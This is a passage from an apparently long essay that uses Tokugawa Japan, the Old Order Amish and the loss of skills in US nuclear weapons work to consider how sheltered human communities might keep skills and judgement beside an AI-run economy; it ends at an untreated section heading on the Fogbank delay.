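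Most historians now consider "closed country", or *sakoku*, a misleading name for this system. Arano, in *Foreign Relations in Early Modern Japan*, calls the four routes "portals" and describes the policy as maritime restrictions similar to those in China and Korea at the time. The shoguns received 12 diplomatic missions from Korea and 18 from Ryukyu. An essay published by the Association for Asian Studies gives the historian Ronald Toby much of the credit for establishing that Japan was not closed. Toby argued in the 1980s that the shoguns used diplomacy to make their rule look legitimate at home. The word *sakoku* dates only from 1801, when Shizuki Tadao, a former Nagasaki interpreter, coined it to translate an essay by a German doctor who had worked on Dejima.

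Arano and Toby are right about diplomacy, but the old name is more accurate for trade and travel. *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (Bernhofen and Brown, 2005) reports that the Dutch could send one ship a year. Chinese merchants sent 10 to 15 in the busiest part of the eighteenth century, but only three or four by the 1820s. In the mid-1840s, exports through Nagasaki were worth 1.2 cents per person a year. That figure leaves out the other three routes, but trade with Korea had nearly ceased by 1770. *When and how did Japan catch up with Korea?* (Lee, 2006) puts all foreign trade at less than 1% of Japan's economy around 1800. Because few goods came in and almost nobody left, most of the contact that mattered for knowledge came through books and news.

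### Growth behind the restrictions

Japan's economy grew during these centuries, though more slowly than Britain's. Bassino, Broadberry and colleagues (2018), in *Japan and the Great Divergence, 730-1874*, estimated GDP per head from land surveys, population counts, wages and the size of towns. Their estimates are in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries.

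| Year | Japan | Britain | Japan as a share of Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 667 | 1,077 | 62% |
| 1721 | 675 | 1,605 | 42% |
| 1804 | 828 | 2,080 | 40% |
| 1846 | 903 | 2,997 | 30% |
| 1874 | 1,011 | 4,191 | 24% |

Japan's output per head hardly changed between 1600 and 1721, but its population almost doubled. Output per head then rose by about a third between 1721 and 1846, or 0.23% a year, before any treaty opened the ports. Japan still fell behind Britain, where output per head rose by 87% over the same period.

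Bassino and colleagues allow for an error of about 10% in the Japanese figures, which is too small to affect the comparison with Britain. The figures for industry and services are a bigger concern because these sectors left few direct records. Bassino and colleagues infer the sectors' size from population density and the share of people living in towns, using relationships measured between 1874 and 1909. According to *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025), the economic historian Yuzuru Kumon objects that there is no direct evidence of growth in these sectors.

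Farming is better documented. Farm output per head rose from 1.32 koku in 1721 to 1.76 in 1846. A koku is about 150 kilograms of rice, roughly enough to feed one person for a year. The output figures are partly interpolated between surveys from the 1640s and 1870s, so the growth rate is uncertain, but nothing in the record suggests a general decline.

Ordinary workers shared in the growth. *Pre-Modern Economic Growth Revisited* (Saito, 2005) found that real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose along with output in Tokugawa Japan. In Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands, output per head grew by 0.22% a year between 1500 and 1750, yet real wages fell by 10%. Saito argues that Japan lacked the overseas merchants and large capitalist farms that helped to widen inequality in northwestern Europe, and that it also grew more slowly because it lacked them.

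Farming techniques and markets improved too. By Lee's figures, output per hectare rose by about 29% between 1750 and 1872, while Bassino and colleagues put it at only 13% between 1721 and 1874. Villagers wove cloth and made other goods for sale, and many castle towns shrank as business moved to the countryside. Atsumi and Bernhofen (2011), in *The effects of the unequal treaties on normative, economic and institutional changes*, note that Japan had large money-changing houses, which worked much like banks, and the world's first futures market for rice.

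Schools multiplied as well. Lee estimates that Japan had about 5,000 private elementary schools around 1800, while Korea, with about half the population, had twice as many. By 1875 Japan had 13,816. In *Japanese Economic Growth during the Edo Period*, Tamaki (2014) thinks greater prosperity allowed farmers and craftsmen to send their children to these schools. The restrictions did not stop people from building institutions.

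Japan even gained some skills because it imported less. In the seventeenth century it paid for Chinese silk, sugar and cotton with silver, but its silver mines were running out. According to Atsumi and Bernhofen, Kyoto's weavers imported almost all their raw silk until 1683. Imports supplied about 9% of it by 1715–1724 and 2% by 1747, when Japanese growers were producing about 240 tonnes a year for the city. The shogun Yoshimune, who took power in 1716, encouraged farmers to grow ginseng to replace Korean imports. After the ports opened in 1859, raw silk became Japan's most valuable export.

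Japan's silk growers had customers because foreign silk had become scarce, an incentive that steady deliveries from an AI-run frontier would remove.

### Ships and guns

Japan lost the ability to build ocean-going ships. In the early seventeenth century, its merchants sailed to Southeast Asia under licence from the shogun, and shipwrights near Sendai, with Spanish help, built a galleon that crossed the Pacific to Mexico. The ban on overseas travel left such ships without a purpose, and Tamaki notes that the government also banned big ships. It later relaxed the size limit for merchants, and some coastal vessels could carry 150 tonnes of rice. But they had a single large sail and no watertight deck, and storms sometimes blew them into the Pacific, where their crews drifted for months.

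The government removed the reason to build the ships, and the shipwrights who knew how to make them died without passing on the skill. This absolute loss had nothing to do with a shortage of learners. A sheltered community could lose a skill in the same way if its own rules forbade people to practise it.

Some shipwrights relearned the skill quickly once they had teachers. In December 1854 a tsunami crippled the Russian frigate *Diana*, which later sank. Carpenters in the fishing village of Heda worked with the stranded crew to build a schooner in a few months, then built several more of the same type. But the new methods spread slowly to other shipyards. Bernhofen and Brown cite the historian Erich Pauer, who found that most craftsmen could not readily adapt their existing skills to these methods.

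Firearms are a more doubtful example of loss. Portuguese traders brought the matchlock musket to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making guns in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan then deliberately returned to the sword. In his account, the shoguns took control of gunmaking and ordered fewer and fewer guns. The samurai, or warrior class, supported this because a peasant with a gun could kill a trained swordsman. With nuclear weapons in mind, Perrin wanted to show that a country can renounce a powerful weapon.

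Perrin's critics reply that Japan never gave up guns. Daimyo kept firearms in their armouries, and *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, by the historian David Howell, describes farmers who used guns to protect their crops from wild animals. Peace explains much of what Perrin noticed, since Japan fought no major war between 1638 and the 1860s. The samurai became officials and, in Tamaki's view, forgot how to fight.

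Japan's gunsmiths still knew their craft but had little reason to improve it. A smith in 1850 could make much the same matchlock as his ancestors had made in 1600, while European armies were adopting rifles that fired in the rain. For firearms, then, the main result was that Japan fell behind Europe.

### Steam, iron and chemistry

Japan fell furthest behind in the fields that changed most during Europe's industrial revolution. Its people still spun and wove cotton by hand, as the British had in the mid-eighteenth century. They made iron in small batches by methods that Bernhofen and Brown compare with those of fifteenth-century Europe. Between the 1780s and 1840, new machines and processes cut the real price of British cotton cloth and yarn by three-quarters and the price of iron by three-fifths. Japan had no working steam engines when American steamships arrived in 1853.

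People could know about a technology without being able to use it. The physician Udagawa Yōan began publishing a large textbook of European chemistry in 1837, based on Dutch books, and coined Japanese words for oxygen and hydrogen that are still in use. Japanese scholars could follow parts of the subject, but no one around them could produce chemicals on the scale of Europe's factories, which were already making sulphuric acid and soda.

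Artillery worried the government most because foreign ships could use it against coastal cities. Japanese foundries could cast bronze cannon, but bronze was expensive, and they could not make large iron guns that were safe to fire.

### Learning through Nagasaki

The Dutch on Dejima supplied news as well as goods. According to Tamaki, the government demanded a report on foreign affairs whenever one of their ships arrived, and kept the information to itself. Hereditary families of interpreters in Nagasaki translated the reports. They were few, but they passed on Dutch for generations because the government always needed it.

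In 1630 the government banned Chinese-language books by Jesuit missionaries, including works on astronomy and mathematics, because it feared Christian teaching. The shogun Yoshimune eased the ban in 1720, allowing in books that did not promote Christianity. He wanted a better calendar, which required better astronomy, and he later had two scholars study Dutch. European knowledge that reached Japan in this way became known as *rangaku*, or Dutch learning.

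The most famous translation was of a medical book. In 1771 the physicians Sugita Genpaku and Maeno Ryōtaku watched the dissection of an executed criminal in Edo, now Tokyo. They had brought a Dutch edition of a German anatomy book, and found that its drawings matched the body better than the Chinese medical texts they had studied. They began to translate it with a few colleagues, although Maeno knew only a little Dutch, the others knew hardly any, and they had no proper dictionary. Sugita later recalled spending a whole day on one simple sentence. They had to invent words for things that Japanese medicine had not named, including nerves, and published the translation, *Kaitai Shinsho*, in 1774.

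The translators could not yet read the book's text, but they could trust the book because they had compared its pictures with a real body at the dissection. People in a sheltered community could check some of an AI-run frontier's claims in the same way, though not claims about long-term effects.

Dutch learning then spread to map-making, clocks, telescopes and, as foreign ships became more threatening, weapons. The domain of Saga helped guard Nagasaki harbour. In 1850 its engineers built a reverberatory furnace, which melts iron with heat reflected from a curved roof so that the metal does not touch the fuel. None of them had seen such a furnace, and they worked from a Dutch manual by Ulrich Huguenin, an artillery officer, about casting cannon at a foundry in Liège.

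Their first castings failed, and they needed many attempts to produce usable guns. The manual left out some of what they needed to know, but Japan already had people with related skills who could fill some of the gaps. In Satsuma, where engineers built a similar furnace from the same book, potters helped make bricks that could withstand the heat. Ōshima Takatō, who had helped translate the manual, built a blast furnace at Kamaishi in 1857.

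The furnaces show that people with a good manual can reproduce a technology without a teacher if they already have skilled craftsmen and can keep trying after repeated failures. Atsumi and Bernhofen report Pauer's suggestion that Japan's industrial revolution began with these cannon works because they were the first to organise production like a factory. But the works had little effect on the wider economy for another twenty years.

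### The cost of staying out of world trade

Bernhofen and Brown treated the opening of Japan's ports in 1859 as a natural experiment to estimate how much income the Japanese gave up by trading so little. They asked how much more income people would have needed in 1851–1853, the last years before the treaties, to afford what they could have had under open trade.

To estimate how much Japan would have traded in the early 1850s without the restrictions, Bernhofen and Brown took its actual imports and exports from 1868 to 1875 and scaled them down to allow for economic growth in the intervening years. They chose 1868 to 1875 because trade was free but few foreign machines had arrived, so most producers were still using their old methods.

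They then valued all these goods at 1851–1853 prices and subtracted exports from imports. Suppose Japan exported silk worth 10 ryō (the gold coin of the time) at those prices and received cloth that would have cost 14 ryō. The gain would be at most 4 ryō, and it could be smaller because each extra bale of silk may cost more to produce than the last.

The average gain was 0.22 ryō per person a year. Estimates of GDP per head at the time range from about 2.4 to 4.1 ryō, which puts the gain at 5% to 9% of GDP. Bernhofen and Brown conclude that it was at most 8% or 9%. Nearly two-thirds of the gain came from woollen cloth, which Japan did not make, and Western muskets. The pre-1859 prices of these goods are among the hardest to estimate, because so few reached Japan before then.

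The economist Richard Huber had earlier estimated the benefit of opening at up to 65% of income. Bernhofen and Brown object that he included later years, when Western machinery was arriving, and relied on the wages of urban workers. They cite research by Saito that found no general rise in real wages after the ports opened, and a fall of about half for urban day labourers. Cheap foreign cloth and yarn also forced as much as a fifth of the labour force out of cotton work and into other jobs.

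Even a 9% gain would have raised Japan's GDP per head in 1846 from 30% of Britain's to only about 33%. Japan had lost far more by missing new methods of production than by missing foreign goods. Bernhofen and Brown's figure leaves out the gains from those methods, and they expect that such longer-term gains from trade are usually much larger.

This suggests that a sheltered community could import whatever it liked from an AI-run frontier and still fall far behind in what it could produce on its own.

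### Translating the industrial revolution

Opening the ports did not by itself industrialize Japan. Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of its exports in 1868. Juhász and colleagues find that the share had not grown by 1883, even though the government that replaced the shoguns in 1868 had already reformed taxes, schools, banks and the army. The share then rose to about 60% by 1896.

Juhász and colleagues think Japan's industry began to grow quickly when people could read about modern machinery in Japanese. To test this, they searched library catalogues for books on industry, agriculture, commerce and applied science in 33 languages. In 1870, 84% of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic. There were also few in Japanese, but by 1890 Japanese had more than any other language except English and French.

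Only eight Western technical books appeared in Japanese translation between 1500 and 1860, but the total had reached 608 by 1900. The count excludes medicine and pure science, so it omits the 1774 anatomy book and much other work of Dutch learning. It still suggests that Dutch learning had helped physicians and astronomers more than manufacturers.

The main obstacle to translation was that Japanese had no words for things like "telegraph" or "steam engine", and foreign words spelled out by sound would have meant nothing to readers. Translators instead built new terms from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew. The word for telegraph, *denshin*, combines the characters for "electric" and "message". Translators also had to agree on the new terms. After American warships arrived in 1853, the shogun's government set up an Institute of Barbarian Books, which published an English-Japanese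 dictionary in 1862.

Before the 1860s, about 100 new words a year entered Japanese. The rate rose to about 500 after a large reprint of a dictionary in 1866, and to more than 1,000 after a bigger dictionary appeared in 1871. The Americans had demonstrated a working locomotive and a telegraph in 1854, but the rate hardly changed in the years that followed.

Before good dictionaries existed, a single book could take a year to translate. The lord of Satsuma owned an English book on cotton spinning that his adviser, Ishikawa Masatatsu, could not read. The lord had it translated into Dutch, which Ishikawa knew. Ishikawa founded Japan's first modern cotton-spinning mill, which opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord hired him.

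Of the people Juhász and colleagues could identify who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885, 74% were government employees. Private publishers had little reason to pay for a difficult translation that a competitor could paraphrase. A sheltered community might face the same problem if it wanted textbooks explaining the frontier's methods to its engineers.

Juhász and colleagues compared industries to find out whether the books made a difference. They measured how closely the wording of 460 English technical manuals matched that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. The match was close for manuals on textiles and weak for those on charcoal. Industries with a close match had the most to gain from translated British knowledge.

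Those industries did grow faster in Japan between 1880 and 1910. In industries whose match was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between industries, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity grew 1.2 points faster. The pattern appeared in Japan only from about 1890, after the burst of translation. It also appeared, more weakly, in places where people spoke English, French, German or Italian, but not, on average, elsewhere.

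The timing makes it unlikely that open ports or the reforms of the 1870s were enough on their own. But British knowledge came from people as well as books. The government hired about 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who supplied 9,506 person-years of training, 59% of it from native English speakers. One Japanese official who bought equipment abroad called such a teacher a "live machine" to accompany the lifeless ones. The foreigners probably helped the same industries as the books, so the comparison cannot fully separate their effects.

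Schooling expanded at the same time. Attendance became compulsory in 1872, and between 1874 and 1890 the share of children in elementary school rose from 40% to 91% for boys and from 15% to 72% for girls. Many of these children were old enough to work in factories when exports took off.

Juhász and colleagues call translated knowledge necessary but not sufficient, and Japan's history supports that claim. With books, teachers and schools together, Japan caught up quickly in some industries. It had hardly any modern textile mills in 1870, but by 1910 its spinning and weaving mills produced 96% to 98% as much per unit of capital as Britain's.

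### A faster rival

Japan could catch up partly because the technology it needed was old and did not change too quickly. Juhász and colleagues cite research that found an average delay of 45 years between an invention and its adoption in another country. Mechanised cotton spinning began in eighteenth-century Britain, but in 1911 most poorer countries were still trying to establish it. A Japanese mill could therefore start with decades-old methods and still sell its yarn.

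A faster rival would have left Japan much less time. Between 1721 and 1846, Britain's output per head grew by 0.5% a year, and Japan's fell from 42% of Britain's to 30%. If British output per head had grown by 5% a year, the same relative fall would have taken about seven years. By the time Japanese engineers had translated a manual, nobody abroad might have wanted to buy the goods it described. The engineers could still have used the methods at home, since an old spinning machine makes good yarn, but they would have struggled to sell enough abroad to pay for foreign machines and teachers.

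AI could also speed up some of the catching up. A modern system could translate Ishikawa's spinning book in minutes and answer his questions about it. But people would still need years of education to follow advanced work, and Japan took 18 years from the start of compulsory schooling to get nine in ten boys into class. Some of the frontier's methods might also be too complex for people to learn at all. European manuals suited Japanese readers because people had written them for other people to use.

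Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–1842, and the news alarmed officials in Edo. Some reformers began to plan, and Saga built its furnace, but the central government did little until the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with a squadron of warships in 1853. Perry threatened to use force if Japan refused a treaty. The government signed one in 1854 and a broader commercial treaty in 1858, hoping to avoid a war it expected to lose.

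By then, Dutch learning had given some officials a fair idea of Western military power, but Japan was still too weak to refuse Western demands. The 1858 treaty opened more ports, exempted foreigners from Japanese law and took away Japan's right to set its own tariffs. Western warships bombarded one domain in 1864 after it tried to keep foreign ships out of the strait at Shimonoseki.

A sheltered community's right to restrict contact, or to inspect what AI systems do, would likewise depend on the more powerful side continuing to respect it. Japan spent decades building an army, a navy and a modern legal system before the Western powers agreed to give up their privileges, and it regained full control of its tariffs only in 1911.

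## The Old Order Amish beside a modern economy

The Old Order Amish have lived for more than two centuries beside Americans who are far richer and more numerous, and who have mostly let them live as they choose. Their Christian church grew out of the Anabaptist movement in sixteenth-century Switzerland, which baptised adults instead of infants. They travel by horse and buggy, limit many other technologies and leave school at about 14. Their farms stand among everyone else's, so they cannot control contact at a few ports as the Tokugawa shoguns could.

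### Large families who mostly stay

About 421,200 Amish people lived in North America in June 2026, according to the *Amish Population Profile 2026* from Elizabethtown College's Young Center, which studies the Amish and related churches. The population had grown by 10,245 in a year and by 32% since 2017, a pace that would double it in about 22 years. Families founded 43 settlements in the last year, and no existing settlement dissolved.

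Few outsiders join the Amish, but Amish couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of those children join the church as young adults. At five children per couple and 85% retention, about four people replace every two parents. With families of that size, the population would hold steady even if only 40% stayed.

A sheltered community with smaller families would need far more of its children to stay. With two children per couple and the Amish retention rate, it would shrink by 15% each generation and lose nearly half its people in a century. It would probably have fewer apprentice surgeons and lens grinders as well.

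### How a congregation decides about telephones

Amish church rules are called the Ordnung, German for "order". The Young Center describes them as regulations, usually unwritten, that members pass on by practice and word of mouth. They forbid people to own cars, televisions or personal computers, to take electricity from public power lines, or to attend high school. Each of the 3,285 districts, or congregations, decides the details for itself. Most districts have 20 to 40 households.

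*You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015), by the historian Steven Nolt, describes how the Old Order Amish decide whether to accept a new device. A few members often try it before there is a rule about it. Others watch, talk it over and find out what neighbouring districts allow. Twice a year, before communion, the members review the Ordnung together, and every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. The bishop cannot decide for them, but he can delay a change by keeping it off the agenda or let it spread by ignoring it. The members may accept the device, restrict it, or ask the people who tried it to give it up. *The Amish* (2013), by Donald Kraybill, Karen Johnson-Weiner and Nolt, is a comprehensive scholarly account of the Amish.

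The Old Order Amish care less about a device's efficiency than about whether it makes people independent of one another. Many districts therefore let members use things they may not own. A man who hires a driver still relies on somebody else, which he would not have to do if he owned a car.

In the early 1900s, Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones. Gossip over the lines caused repeated quarrels, and in 1910 the households disconnected their phones. The church had concluded that callers missed too much by not seeing each other's faces and gestures. But a telephone was still useful at times, so groups of families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. Business owners later moved their phones closer to their shops, though some advertised that the best time to call was between 6:30 and 7:00 a.m., when they would be beside an outdoor phone.

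Amish builders began using cell phones in the early 1990s, on sites that had no landlines yet. Nolt thinks most districts would gradually have accepted cell phones if they had remained simple telephones. But after 2007, cell phones gave people fast, private access to the internet, which the Amish already avoided. Some districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania then settled on a wireless box that connects an ordinary cordless phone to the mobile network. The box carries calls but no texts or internet, and it is hard to hide. Members who had cell phones replaced them with the box.

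The media researcher Lindsay Ems, in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, describes a similar "black-box phone" in a settlement that sent out about 100 building crews a day. But she repeatedly met people who owned cell phones against their church's rules, and one minister had a smartphone and a Facebook account. Ems attributes this to members' freedom to fit tools to their work and values. Such phone use also suggests that a district will struggle to enforce a rule that costs its members business.

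### Buggies and compressed air

Because the Amish are not allowed to own cars, they have kept the crafts that cars destroyed elsewhere. Roughly 66,000 to 131,000 Amish households need buggies, harness and horseshoes, so the people who make them have steady work and a reason to train apprentices. If other Americans ever needed to farm with horses again, they could learn from the Amish, as the Polar Inuit relearned the kayak from migrants.

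Cars are on sale near the Amish, but the church's rule against owning them creates demand for buggies. Amish buggy makers therefore don't depend on outside goods being scarce, as Japan's silk growers did. A sheltered community could similarly protect its lens grinders by refusing imported spectacles, if its members accepted worse or more expensive local ones.

The Amish have also developed new crafts to get around their own restrictions. *Everything You Want to Know About*, a guide to the Amish and technology by the furniture seller DutchCrafters, mentions power tools that the Amish have adapted to run on hydraulic or pneumatic power. In a typical pneumatic workshop, a diesel engine drives a compressor, pipes carry the compressed air to each machine, and an air motor replaces the electric one. Some Amish use solar panels and diesel-powered laundry machines, according to Amish America's *Do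 Amish use technology?*

One entrepreneur Nolt interviewed holds patents and runs a shop with state-of-the-art machining equipment, but refuses to have a cell phone. In 2005 Allen Hoover, a member of a horse-and-buggy Mennonite church, created a computer for Amish and Mennonite businesses that handles documents and invoices but has no internet connection, sound or games. Amish craftsmen can therefore invent things, though mostly by modifying what outsiders have made.

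### School until the eighth grade

A Wisconsin county court convicted three fathers, two of them Old Order Amish, of keeping their children out of school after the eighth grade, and fined them $5 each. The children were 14 and 15, and state law required attendance until 16. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the convictions violated the fathers' freedom of religion.

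The Court found that high school would separate teenagers from their community while they were learning its work and preparing for baptism. John Hostetler, a sociologist who had grown up Amish, testified that compulsory high school would ultimately destroy the Old Order Amish church community in the United States. Wisconsin argued that children needed the extra schooling to become capable citizens and support themselves. The Court accepted both aims but decided that another year or two of classes would do little to advance them. Amish eighth-graders did about as well as other children in basic skills. The county's Amish had no known record of crime, unemployment or public assistance.

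The judges were also impressed by how the Amish taught teenagers through farm and household work. Under a compromise in Pennsylvania, Amish teenagers attended class for only three hours a week and spent the rest working under their parents' supervision and keeping a journal. The arrangement gave them years to pick up tacit knowledge from experienced adults.

But the evidence showed only that Amish teaching prepared children for Amish life. The education researcher Donald Erickson, who praised this teaching in court, said the Amish "aren't purporting to be learned people". Nobody tested whether they could evaluate a drug trial or an engineer's safety report, as the inspectors of an AI-run frontier would have to.

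Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, objected that the Court had heard from only one of the three children. He wrote that a child who wanted to be a pianist or an astronaut would have to break with Amish tradition. He cited a Pennsylvania church that had lost 30% of its young people and reports of losses up to 50% elsewhere. The present rate is lower, but as many as one Amish child in seven still grows up to live outside the church, with an education designed for Amish life.

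The ruling would be little help to a new sheltered community in the United States, because the Court said it was protecting a religious way of life with a three-century history. It would not have protected someone like Henry David Thoreau, who withdrew to Walden Pond for philosophical reasons, or a group that had recently discovered a better way to raise children.

### What comes from outside

Amish workshops use engines, steel and diesel fuel from the wider economy, and many of their customers are outsiders. Ems met a furniture maker whose mostly non-Amish contacts had moved all their ordering online, which put his business at risk because he did not use the internet. He found a service that turns emails into faxes. An AI-run frontier might not buy furniture from people at all.

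The surrounding society also protects the Amish. The Ordnung forbids them to join the armed forces that defend the country, and EBSCO's *Amish Culture* notes that they are exempt from any military draft. Congress lets them opt out of Social Security, the public pension system, if they give up its benefits and look after their own dependants.

The Amish have no doctors of their own, because they do not go to high school or college. *Health Needs Assessment of Five Pennsylvania Plain Populations* reports that Amish and similar Mennonite groups use modern medicine and rely on outsiders to provide it. They also depend on outsiders in court. A non-Amish lawyer, William Ball, argued for their right to avoid high school, and their expert witnesses were university scholars.

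If deliveries from outside stopped, Amish farmers would still know how to plough with horses. But their engines would run out of fuel, and nobody in the community could make antibiotics. The Amish have therefore lost little skill in the crafts they practise, but they lag very far behind the surrounding economy in medicine and engineering.

### Judging telephones and judging vaccines

The Amish are well placed to judge how a device affects family and church life because they can see the effects. The households that disconnected their telephones in 1910 had lived with the quarrels the telephones caused. The Amish can also wait and see how a device affects their neighbours. An Amish deli owner considering a computer told WILL, an Illinois public radio station, that one should be neither the first nor the last in the neighbourhood to adopt something new. People beside an AI-run frontier might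 have nobody to watch, since hardly any humans would live or work on the frontier.

Vaccination is harder to judge by watching, because people do not notice the illnesses it prevents. In 2014 two unvaccinated Amish men returned to Ohio from the Philippines with measles. *A Measles Outbreak in an Underimmunized Amish Community in Ohio* (2016) reports that 383 people caught the disease in four months, almost all of them Amish. About 14% of people in the affected Amish households had received any measles vaccine, compared with more than 88% of other Ohioans.

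Once measles was spreading, many Amish people asked for the vaccine, and health workers gave it to more than 10,000 people. About 1% of the settlement's 32,630 Amish residents fell ill. Isolation, quarantine and vaccination helped contain the outbreak, and widespread immunity among the neighbours limited its spread beyond the Amish. The Amish responded sensibly to a danger they could see, but they needed outsiders to make the vaccine and organise the response.

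A person can understand a vaccine and still refuse it. The Hospitalist notes that the Amish church does not specifically prohibit vaccination, but that members' beliefs limit their use of preventive care. Some Amish parents in New York object because they associate vaccine development with abortion, a moral objection that more schooling might not change. Many people with university degrees also refuse vaccines.

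Genetic disease shows more clearly what the Amish can and cannot check. About 400 settlers founded the Lancaster community, and their descendants marry within the church. For *Exonic Variation and Its Clinical Impact in 7221 Old Order Amish*, Mitchell, Onyenobi and colleagues (2025) sequenced the protein-coding genes of at least a third of the adults there. About 5.2% had two copies of a harmful recessive variant, which usually causes disease only when inherited from both parents. In 24.3% of couples, the spouses had a harmful variant in common, so each child had about a one in four chance of inheriting two copies.

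Parents can see that a child is ill but cannot identify the genetic variant responsible. Scientists at the Clinic for Special Children, a Lancaster centre that treats Amish and Mennonite children, helped develop a test for the variants that matter most in these communities. Families often accept what such clinics offer. *Care for Amish and Mennonite children with cystic fibrosis* (Henderson and Anbar, 2009) describes 12 patients at a New York hospital whose families agreed to preventive treatment, home antibiotics and some vaccines.

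*Glycogen storage disease type 1a in the Ohio Amish* reports that diagnosis was delayed by several months for many patients, even though their clinic was in the community and doctors already knew the local variant. Parents can judge whether treatment makes a child healthier, but they have to trust outsiders about the genetics.

### Living apart with permission

The Amish are the best evidence that people can opt out of much of a modern economy without dying out or losing their institutions. Some plans for human territories beside an AI economy cite them as a precedent. An UnHerd article, drawing on the work of the technology scholar Jameson Wetmore, argues that the Amish deliberate together about technologies that everyone else adopts without making a collective choice.

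How freely individuals choose to stay is less clear. A young person who leaves has to find work without a high school diploma, and Ems says shunning can devastate members whom the church expels. These hardships partly explain the high retention, although the Amish would hardly have kept at least 85% of their children if most of them were miserable.

The main objection is that the Amish depend on a society they do not control. Small towns do too, but a child from a small town can become a doctor, a judge or an engineer and still live there, while an Amish child would have to leave the church to enter those professions. The Amish also make up only about 0.1% of the US population, so they have little power to stop the majority from changing its rules.

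New York ended religious exemptions from school vaccination in 2019, after a large measles outbreak centred on non-Amish communities. The state later fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000. They sued, and the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the vaccination law in *Miller v. McDonald* (2026). The court distinguished the case from *Yoder* because the law did not control what children learned or interfere with their religious upbringing. It also rejected the argument that the Amish posed little risk because they lived apart, since measles, whooping cough and other diseases had recently spread in some Amish communities.

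The appeals court had reached the same result in 2025, but the Supreme Court set that judgment aside that December and told the appeals court to reconsider. According to *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal*, the Supreme Court had never done this to a ruling that upheld a vaccine mandate without religious exemptions. *Chautauqua Co. Amish school at center of vaccine case* (Wooten, October 2026) reported that the dispute could reach the Supreme Court again. On 3 December, the justices turned down a Maine father who wanted a religious exemption for his son (NPR, *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds*, 2026). Two of the nine justices would have granted his request.

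## Skills lost in nuclear weapons work

People without writing can lose a craft when its last practitioners die, and even a country with archives and universities can lose skills when experienced workers leave. The United States has catalogued documents about its nuclear weapons since the 1940s and spends billions of dollars on maintaining them. Yet about ten years after it stopped making one of the materials in its warheads, nearly everyone who knew how to make it had gone, and the first attempts to start again failed.

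### What designers could not write down

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) asked how much of a weapons designer's knowledge exists only in people. The two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, including designers and the computing experts who supported them. They kept to unclassified matters and asked how people worked rather than how particular weapons worked. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the study almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines*.

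By the late 1980s, designers relied on computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines. The programs rested on well-established physics but left some of it out. One interviewee estimated that they explained 95% of what happened at best, and sometimes only half. Designers therefore checked every program against real test results. They thought a prediction was pretty good if the result came within 25% of it, and sometimes nobody knew why a program had given the right answer.

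Designers used what they called judgement to decide when to trust a program. They learned it by working beside senior colleagues, who reviewed their proposals, and by seeing which predictions failed. One designer tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up, saying, "It's too dynamic." Newcomers needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Two interviewees estimated that the United States had about fifty and about seventy good designers in the late 1980s. The effective population for this skill was therefore tiny, even though the country had more than 240 million people.

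Factory workers had unwritten knowledge too. In one production step, they judged by eye when a surface was clean enough, because engineers had found no instrument that worked as well. For each type of weapon, designers at the Livermore laboratory in California answered 150 to 200 queries a month about whether a scratch or nick on a part mattered. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote one assessment of weapons production: "Documentation has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication."

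The designers had a motive for saying such things. Some of them were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, and the need for tests to learn a skill is a good argument for more tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, so they also looked at how weapons programmes had developed.

In 1942 the planners of the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the first atomic bombs, made room for 43 people. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join because the job would be too easy. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. MacKenzie and Spinardi, describing their study in The Independent, said that technological skill had turned out to be just as important as nuclear physics. The growth of Los Alamos shows that the engineering was hard, but not that engineers would have been unable to write down their solutions afterwards.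 The Soviet and British programmes are better evidence, because both began by trying to reproduce an American design and had to reinvent much of it.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could, in an important but qualified sense, be "uninvented". If everyone stopped designing and making them for perhaps two generations, the last experts would die without successors. The physics would still be in print, but anyone who wanted to build the weapons again would have to reinvent part of the work.

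They raised the main objections themselves. Later builders would know that a bomb could be built, which the first builders did not. Knowing this wouldn't teach them the skills, but it would make them less likely to give up after early failures. The Soviet government put only modest resources into an atomic bomb until the American bombs of 1945 proved that one could work, and then made it a top priority. Some of the necessary skills would also survive in civilian industries, and a cruder design might need less skill.

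These objections weaken the claim considerably. People who know that something once worked can justify spending years on failed attempts, and a sheltered community that forgot how to make clear glass would at least know that its grandparents had made it.

Another objection is that better computing can make up for lost skills. The United States stopped full-scale tests in 1992, and its laboratories have since certified weapons with the help of simulations and smaller experiments. Many designers dreaded this change. One recalled that during an earlier three-year pause in testing, which began in 1958, people came to trust their calculations more, and added that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". The laboratories have coped for more than thirty years, which suggests that the designers were too pessimistic. But without full-scale tests, the laboratories have lost their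 most direct way to check whether their judgement has declined. The simulations also depend on past practice, because programmers checked them against old test results.

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that a country makes disarmament hard to reverse by taking apart a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, and by changing what the weapons mean to people. On this view, a skill is much easier to recover while the laboratories, suppliers and customers around it still exist.

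### The Fogbank delay

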